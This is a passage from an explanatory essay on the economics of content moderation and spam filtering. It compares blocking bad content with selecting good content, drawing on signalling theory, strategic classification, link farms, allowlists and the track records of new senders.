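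Similarly, a better spam filter can help spammers as well as readers. In the first table for Ball and colleagues' model, the reader ignores the whole inbox when the filter catches 60% of bad messages, so spammers gain nothing. When it catches 90%, the reader starts reading again and sometimes accepts a bad message.

### What a moderator can guarantee

These models all assume that people calculate their best response. Kominers and Shapiro (2024), in *Robust Content Moderation*, instead ask what a moderator can guarantee whatever senders and readers do. Their moderator can block, flag or secretly alter any message. They prove that the moderator can reliably change what readers do only by removing information, so that no reader can reconstruct what the original message revealed about the world.

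Their main example is a message with instructions for building a bomb. A platform can remove the information by erasing all such instructions, but not by erasing only the correct ones, because a sender can list the steps in reverse order and readers can turn them round. Visible blocking can also fail. If a platform blocks a message only when it contains one particular recipe, a reader who knows this policy can work out the recipe from seeing that the message was blocked.

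Readers who want a message can look for copies that the filter missed, or switch to another platform. Blocking nine out of ten copies may therefore do little to stop them, though it would do a lot of good for people who never wanted the message. So strictness is more useful against spam and fraud, where readers are victims, than against material that readers are looking for.

Removing information can itself do harm. If the same chemistry also makes fertilizer, removing it prevents farmers from using it too. Kominers and Shapiro show that, in general, a moderator can rule out the worst outcomes and keep all the better ones only if the better ones don't depend on the information that makes the worst ones possible.

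False claims are a harder case. Suppose someone would call a vaccine unsafe whatever the evidence showed. Their claim contains no information about the vaccine, so the moderator has none to remove. A "false" label adds information, but only for readers who trust whoever wrote it. Others can ignore it and act as they would have without it.

To compare this with practice, Kominers and Shapiro compiled a history of the major platforms' rules. Most platforms have had rules on personal information, copyright and spam since they launched or soon after. Fact-checking came later, and X and Meta have since ended it or cut it back sharply. This fits the theory, but it's weak evidence, because fact-checking is also expensive and politically contentious, as the paper acknowledges. (Kominers is a research partner at a16z crypto, which invests in social media platforms and reviewed a draft for compliance.)

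A policy without a guarantee can still work most of the time. Kominers and Shapiro cite survey experiments in which people believed statements less after seeing them flagged as false. In one, the effect held even for people who had little trust in fact-checkers. An operator who rejected every measure that a determined reader could ignore would give up many useful ones.

The paper also applies the result to language models. A model can easily encode forbidden information, which gives the moderator more disguises to deal with. But a developer can in principle leave the information out of the model's training data, which nobody can do with a human sender. In practice this is difficult and can make the model's answers worse.

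### Who bears the false positives

The threshold rule adds up harm across all messages, so the total can be low even when a small group bears most of it. Suppose 1,000 posts score about 0.91, and 100 of them come from people whose ordinary vocabulary resembles banned content. These people might speak a dialect in which friends greet each other with a word that outsiders use as an insult, or belong to a support group for survivors of abuse.

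| | This group | Everyone else | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad posts | 50 | 860 | 910 |
| Good posts | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Bad share | 50% | 96% | 91% |
| Cost of blocking, at 10 per good post | 500 | 400 | 900 |
| Cost of delivering, at 1 per bad post | 50 | 860 | 910 |

Blocking all of these posts causes a slightly smaller loss than delivering them all, so the rule favours blocking. The group wrote 10% of the posts but bears 56% of the false positives. If the operator could tell the two groups apart, delivering this group's posts and blocking the rest would cause a loss of 450, half the loss from blocking them all.

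A classifier that adds up word weights easily makes this kind of mistake, because it gives a word the same weight whoever writes it. Calhoun's complaint about TikTok also concerned this kind of uneven burden.

The operator's figures may understate how often the filter wrongly blocks a group's posts. If the people who label posts don't know the group's dialect, they will mark a friendly greeting as abuse, and the operator will count the wrongful block as a success. The number of recorded mistakes also falls when group members disguise their words or leave the platform. To find the real rate, the operator has to sample each group's blocked posts separately and have them labelled by people who understand that group's dialect.

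Setting a more lenient threshold for posts in the dialect would reduce false positives, but it would also give abusive senders a reason to imitate the dialect. If enough of them did so, the share of those posts that are abusive would rise, and the operator would have to tighten the threshold again. Leniency based on an account's history is harder to exploit, but it doesn't help new members of the group. Their best protection may be a quick appeal to someone who knows the dialect. Such appeals also reduce the harm from each false positive, which under the threshold rule is a reason to make the filter stricter.

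## Blocking the bad or selecting the good: how the incentives differ

An appeal lets honest senders give the operator evidence after the filter has blocked their messages. An operator could also ask for evidence first and deliver only content that shows some sign of quality. This is selection. The filters described so far mostly use blocking, which means they deliver everything except the content they identify as bad.

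The case for selection is that it gives honest senders a reason to help the classifier. Under blocking they have none, because their messages normally get through anyway. Bad senders gain by hiding whatever the filter looks for, and honest senders who are wrongly blocked learn to hide things too, as TikTok's creators did. Under selection, honest senders gain by making their quality easy to see, so the people who know the content best start to help the operator.

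Selecting the good also blocks new disguises by default. A filter that accepted only recognisably ordinary comments would have refused the ones from which Gröndahl and colleagues had removed all the spaces, even if its designers had not anticipated that trick.

### Why the score alone changes nothing

The probability that a message is legitimate is one minus the probability that it is spam. A filter that blocks messages with a spam probability above 0.9 therefore delivers the same messages as one that accepts those with at least a 0.1 probability of being legitimate. Raising the second threshold to 0.9 only makes the filter stricter. Many classifiers already count signs of good content, and good-word attacks work by faking those signs.

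Switching from blocking bad content to selecting good content makes a difference if the operator also changes what happens to unclear content. Suppose half of all mail is spam and a message contains no word that a naive Bayes filter has seen before. The filter gives the message a spam probability of 0.5, so an operator who blocks only mail above 0.9 delivers it. An operator who selects good mail refuses it until the sender provides some evidence that it is legitimate.

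This default is a decision about strictness. If losing a good message is ten times worse than delivering a bad one, the operator should refuse unknown content only when more than 91% of it is bad. That might be true of email from strangers, but not of a forum where 2% of newcomers' posts are harmful.

Selection also makes the sender responsible for supplying evidence. Whether this improves what recipients get depends mainly on whether the evidence is easier to fake than to earn.

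### A worked example

Suppose a sender whose content is currently bad gains 10 if it is accepted. Hiding a bad mark, such as a suspicious word, reduces the sender's gain by 1, faking a good mark reduces it by 4, and making the content good reduces it by 6. Making the content good also removes the bad mark and earns the good one. The blocking filter refuses anything with a bad mark, and the selective filter accepts anything with a good mark. The table shows the sender's net gain, with the best choice in bold.

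| What the sender does | Blocking | Selection | Selection, when faking costs 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hides the bad mark | **9** | −1 | −1 |
| Fakes the good mark | −4 | **6** | 3 |
| Makes the content good | 4 | 4 | **4** |

The sender in the table hides bad marks under blocking and fakes good ones under selection, so recipients get bad content either way. Selection still keeps out some people, since someone who values acceptance at only 3 would hide a bad mark but wouldn't fake a good one, which costs 4. But the sender in the table only improves the content once faking costs more than 6.

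Checks can have the same effect without changing the price of a fake. If they catch a share $p$ of fakes and wrongly reject a share $f$ of good content, then faking brings $10(1-p)-4$ and real quality brings $10(1-f)-6$. Quality is the better choice when

$$p-f>0.2$$

A check that catches 30% of fakes and rejects 5% of good content is enough, but one that catches 50% of fakes and rejects 35% of good content isn't, because rejecting that much good content takes away too much of the reward for being honest.

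Some senders, such as fraudsters, have no honest version of their product to offer. If faking costs a fraudster 7, he still gains 3, so faking must cost more than 10 to keep him out.

The example assumes that faking quality takes less effort than achieving it. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) makes the same assumption, because improvement is typically harder than manipulation. This won't be true everywhere. In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people improve when improvement is easy and manipulate when it is hard. If the effort needed for quality were 3 in the table, selection would produce quality without any checks, while blocking would still lead the sender to hide.

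### Marks that cost bad senders more

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) asks when an employer can learn something from a qualification. Applicants know how productive they are and the employer doesn't. Spence argues that the employer can use a signal to tell them apart only if the more productive applicants can acquire it more easily. Otherwise everyone who faces the same wages will make the same choice.

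In his example, one group of workers produces 1 and the other produces 2. An amount $y$ of education costs the first group $y$ and the second group $y/2$. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least $y^*$ of education and 1 to everyone else. If $y^*$ is 1.5, that much education would cost the less productive workers 1.5 and raise their wage by only 1, so they don't get it. It costs the more productive workers 0.75 for the same raise, so they do. Any $y^*$ between 1 and 2 separates the groups, although education in this example makes nobody more productive.

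The original prices in the table have the opposite order. The mark costs 4 to fake and 6 to earn, so it is cheaper for the people it should keep out.

Even a signal that works can leave everybody worse off. If half the workers are in each group and nobody signals, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With signals, the less productive workers get 1. The more productive ones get 2 and spend more than 0.5 on education, so they also end up with less than 1.5.

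The share of less productive workers, $q$, determines who gains from signalling, though it doesn't affect which values of $y^*$ work. Without signals everyone gets $2-q$, and with signals the more productive workers keep $2-y^*/2$. They are better off with signals only if $q>y^*/2$, which requires $q$ to be more than one half because $y^*$ has to be above 1. If only 1% of workers are less productive, the others would get 1.99 without signals but keep less than 1.50 with them.

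Demanding proof from everybody is easier to justify when bad senders outnumber good ones, but that comparison leaves out the recipients. The employer in Spence's model pays the right wage on average even without signals, whereas one phishing email can harm a recipient far more than one good email helps.

### Raising the bar to allow for gaming

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, look for a rule that still makes the right decisions after people respond to it. In their opening example, a school notices that pupils from homes with many books do well. If the school uses the number of books to decide whom to admit, parents can fill an attic with unread ones.

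In their model, the operator publishes a rule, and people change their features if acceptance is worth more to them than the effort of changing. In a simple case, each set of features has an effort level, and moving to a higher level takes effort equal to the difference. The operator can then do nearly as well as possible by basing the rule on the effort level. A feature that people can change without effort gets no weight, however well it predicted quality before. The operator also sets the bar higher to allow for the changes people will make.

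*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) has a similar result for rules that add up weighted features. The best such rule raises the ordinary threshold by the largest amount that anyone could profitably add to their score.

Suppose a marketplace wants sellers with at least 20 real reviews. A fake review costs 2 and acceptance is worth 10, so a seller would buy at most five. The marketplace therefore asks for 25. A seller with 19 real reviews would have to spend 12, which isn't worth it. A seller with 22 can get in by buying three for 6, but is rejected if they refuse to buy fakes. The marketplace accepts the right sellers only if those with 20 to 24 real reviews cheat.

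The method also needs a scale with room at the top, since nobody can ask for more than five stars out of five, and it assumes that people know the rule. According to *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021), people in standard models know the classifier perfectly, but real people may put effort into changing the wrong features. Such mistakes would hurt an honest newcomer more than a spammer who tests the filter every day.

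Hardt and colleagues' approach also applies to blocking. It supports Graham's advice to concentrate on the link, because removing a link to malware makes a spammer's message much less useful. They tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough model of how much each change would hurt a spammer. The method beat a standard classifier even with only a little gaming and large errors in that model. But the spammers' responses followed the researchers' assumptions, so the test doesn't show how actual spammers would have reacted.

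### What silence shows

Two economics papers explain why silence can be a bad sign, though refusing unclear content by default may seem unfair to honest senders who provide no evidence. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) includes a model in which buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples.

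A seller knows how many apples are in a box and can't lie about the number, but can leave it vague. If the label reads "at least six", a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a buyer should assume that a box with no label is empty. The seller therefore does best to disclose the exact number. This works even when there is only one seller and buyers have no other box for comparison.

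Grossman's argument depends on buyers being able to check the claim afterwards with almost no effort or expense. Anyone can count apples or weigh a diamond, but a patient can't easily check a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, and a filter can't easily check that a newsletter is interesting.

Disclosure also has to be nearly free, because the more a label costs, the less its absence reveals about quality. Suppose the boxes are equally likely to hold any number of apples and a label costs as much as ten apples. Sellers with fewer than 20 apples then won't label their boxes. Buyers pay for ten apples, the average in an unlabelled box, so a label would raise these sellers' price by less than it costs. If a label cost as much as 50 apples, nobody would use one, and an operator who treated every unlabelled box as empty would be wrong about nearly all of them.

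Grossman suggests that a warranty can take the place of inspection when buyers can't check quality. Few people can judge how well a car is built, but anyone can see that it has broken down, and a full warranty costs the maker of a bad car more than the maker of a good one.

An email operator could copy this by asking for a deposit of 10 cents per message, which the sender loses if the recipient reports the message as spam. If recipients report one in 1,000 honest newsletters and one in ten spam messages, the deposit costs an honest sender 0.01 cents per message on average and a spammer 1 cent. A spammer who earns 0.02 cents per message would give up. This meets Spence's condition without anybody judging the content. But recipients could report honest senders out of spite, and an operator who kept the deposits would profit from every complaint.

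### Rewarding effort instead of gaming

Telling good senders from bad ones is easier than getting bad senders to improve. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) work out when a scoring rule can get people to improve. In their main example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. Students can study, which helps with both, or cheat on the test and copy the homework.

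Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to both a student's test mark and homework mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark only, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework mark only. Cheating is the fastest way to raise the test mark, and copying is the fastest way to raise the homework mark. But if both marks count equally, an hour of study adds 2 points to the final grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5, so students do best to study. If the test counts for 80%, an hour of cheating adds 2.4 points, so they do better to cheat. With these numbers, studying is the best choice as long as each mark counts for between a third and two thirds of the grade.

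A student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying to match the benefit of an hour of study. That takes longer than studying, so a grading scheme can get students to spend all their time studying. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the student would need only 24 minutes of each. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that no grading scheme that rewards higher marks could then get students to only study. They also prove that if some such scheme can produce the desired effort, a simple weighted sum of the marks can too.

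This gives the operator in the cost example another way to make faking unprofitable. If the filter requires two good marks, and each costs 4 to fake, faking both costs 8. Real quality earns both marks and still costs 6, so the sender improves the content even though the filter catches no fakes. Kleinberg and Raghavan suggest something similar for restaurant rankings. A restaurant can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in, but better food raises both its rating and its number of visitors. This works only if the sender has to fake each mark separately. If the people paid to check in also write good reviews, the second mark adds little.

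Their agents always want the highest possible score, while a sender facing a filter can stop once the message passes. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to pass-or-fail decisions and to people who don't fully understand the rule.

The operator also has to know what real quality consists of. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines gaming as a response that changes the classifier's verdict but not the quality it is meant to predict, and improvement as a response that changes both. Its example is a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. The rule encourages applicants to improve if contributing makes people better engineers, but it only gives them extra work if good engineers simply contribute more. Past data could show the same correlation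 in both cases.

Miller and colleagues prove that reliably designing rules that reward improvement requires solving a problem of cause and effect. An operator can't avoid this by collecting more examples of good and bad content. Suppose accurate articles tend to cite sources. A filter that accepts only articles with sources might lead writers to check their facts, or to add links to pages they haven't read.

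But a mark can encourage quality without causing it. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, the classifier uses only a feature that has no effect on quality, and people still improve because changing the feature along with the cause of quality is easier than changing the feature alone. A programming test works this way if learning to program is the easiest way to pass it.

An operator who only wants to sort content can ignore much of this. In Spence's model, an employer could tell workers apart by their education even though that education taught them nothing useful. The operator still needs to know who can get the mark easily, but not whether getting it improves anyone.

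### Link farms, authenticated spam and allowlists

Search engines select good pages, because thousands may match a query and most people look only at the top few. PageRank, Google's original ranking method, treated a link to a page as a recommendation and gave more weight to links from highly ranked pages. Links were a good sign of quality as long as people linked to pages because they found them useful. Once a high rank was worth money, people began to build link farms, groups of websites that exist mainly to link to a page and raise its rank.

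In the published formula, every page gets a small basic score even if no other page links to it, and passes on 85% of its score through its links. So 1,000 new pages that link only to one shop add 850 times the basic score to the shop's score. Software can make those pages for almost nothing, so a high score costs a link farm much less than it costs a shop that has to earn its links.

A search engine could give the basic score only to a hand-picked set of trusted sites. The farm's pages would then have no score to pass on, and its owner would need links from sites that did. A new honest site would also have no score until one of those sites linked to it.

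Email authentication, a mark that senders can set up themselves, has the same problem. Spammers were the main early users of Sender ID in 2004, and the pattern seems to have continued. According to *Bears and Spam Filters*, a Word to the Wise blog post about email delivery, many spammers learn to send technically clean mail faster and better than legitimate marketers do. As evidence, it mentions legitimate senders' rush to meet Google's and Yahoo's requirements. It compares filters to the bear-proof rubbish bins at Yosemite, where a latch too hard for the cleverest bears to open is also too hard for some tourists.

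The post has no figures to show how large the difference is, but there is good reason to expect one. A spammer can learn the set-up once and use software to repeat it for hundreds of domains, while a florist with a monthly newsletter has to learn it for one domain and may need to pay somebody. Authenticating a domain is therefore easier for the spammer, the reverse of what Spence's condition requires. Authentication is still useful for tracking a domain's reputation.

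An allowlist is the strictest kind of selection. The filter accepts messages from listed senders and refuses all others. If the list contains only people the recipient has written to, spammers can't add themselves on their own. They have to forge a listed address, which authentication makes harder, or steal a listed person's account.

An allowlist works well for a child's account that only relatives should reach, but poorly for a shop, because new customers won't be on it. It can also admit bad content from good senders. If the filter doesn't check messages from listed people, a fraudster who steals one account can reach everyone who has its owner on their allowlist.

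### Newcomers and honest senders who can't afford the proof

A long record of good behaviour is one of the better marks of a good sender, but new senders don't have one. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2019), in *Distinguishing Distributions When Samples Are Strategically Transformed*, calculate how long the record has to be. They compare a good and a bad sender who each try to make their output look as good as possible. An operator can eventually tell them apart if the good sender can produce some set of signals more often than the bad one. Otherwise the bad sender can imitate the good one perfectly, however long the record.

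In one example, a university wants to hire a strong applied researcher but only counts publications at each conference. Half of the applied researcher's ideas are both applied and theoretical, 40% are purely applied and 10% are purely theoretical. A strong theorist has the same share of mixed ideas but only 10% purely applied ones. If both publish everything at a conference that takes any kind of idea, their records look the same. At an applied conference, the applied researcher can publish 90% of her ideas and the theorist only 60%, so she should send her work there.

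If the difference between the two rates is $\varepsilon$, the operator can keep both kinds of mistake at or below a probability of $\delta$ with

$$T\ge\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. With $\delta$ at 5%, the researchers' difference of 30 points requires 67 ideas. For a filter, suppose recipients reply to 30% of a good sender's messages, while a spammer can arrange replies to at most 20%. The operator then needs about 600 messages. If the spammer can reach 28%, about 15,000 are necessary. Zhang and colleagues show that no policy can get by with a much smaller number, in the sense that it has to grow with $1/\varepsilon^2$.

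These figures also assume that senders don't change, so a spammer who bought an aged account would pass.

A filter that blocked all unknown senders would never collect the 600 messages it needs to judge a new sender, so the operator has to deliver some messages on trial. With a limit of 20 a day, a new business would have a sufficient record after a month, and a spammer would reach only 20 people a day from each new account. But a charity that sends 50 emails a year would need 12 years to build the same record.

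Fixed costs are also hard on small senders. If a certificate of good conduct costs 500 dollars, a company that sends a million messages pays 0.05 cents per message, and a charity that sends 100 pays 5 dollars. A spammer who gets 10 million messages out before losing the certificate pays only 0.005 cents, so the fee discourages the charity most and the spammer least. A deposit that senders lose only when recipients complain avoids this, although a small sender still has to find the money in advance.

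In the cost example, an honest sender for whom quality and proof together cost 11 won't apply, so the operator's records of refused content won't include them. To learn about such senders, the operator would have to ask the people who stayed away, as it would with the groups whose good posts a filter wrongly blocks.

### When to use each

Blocking suits places where most content is good and newcomers matter, such as a public forum. It works best when bad content needs something the sender can't remove, such as a link to malware. Selection is a better fit when most unknown content is bad, when there are only a few places to fill, or when a single mistake would be very harmful. For example, an inbox that triggers bank transfers could reasonably accept instructions only from known senders. Selection also requires a mark that is harder for bad senders to get than for good ones. Otherwise, honest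 senders have to obtain proof that spammers can get more easily.

For content that won't change in response to the filter, such as Gao's web pages, there are no incentives to compare, and the operator only has to choose a threshold.

Many operators will want both. They can block what is clearly bad, whoever sent it, deliver other mail from senders with a good record, and let the rest through at a limited rate while its senders build up a record.

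Using both methods also raises the cost of dishonesty. In the cost example, a sender who has to hide the bad mark and fake the good one pays 5 and has a net gain of 5. That still beats the gain of 4 from real quality, but improving now becomes the better choice once faking the good mark costs more than 5, instead of more than 6.

Operators rarely know in advance how hard a new mark will be to fake or to earn honestly, but they can measure some of this before relying on the mark. Redwood timed people who were trying to fool its classifier. An operator could similarly pay testers to fake the mark, and time how long they take. The operator could also time a few honest newcomers trying to earn it. If the testers need an afternoon and the newcomers need a month, the mark will mostly help spammers.
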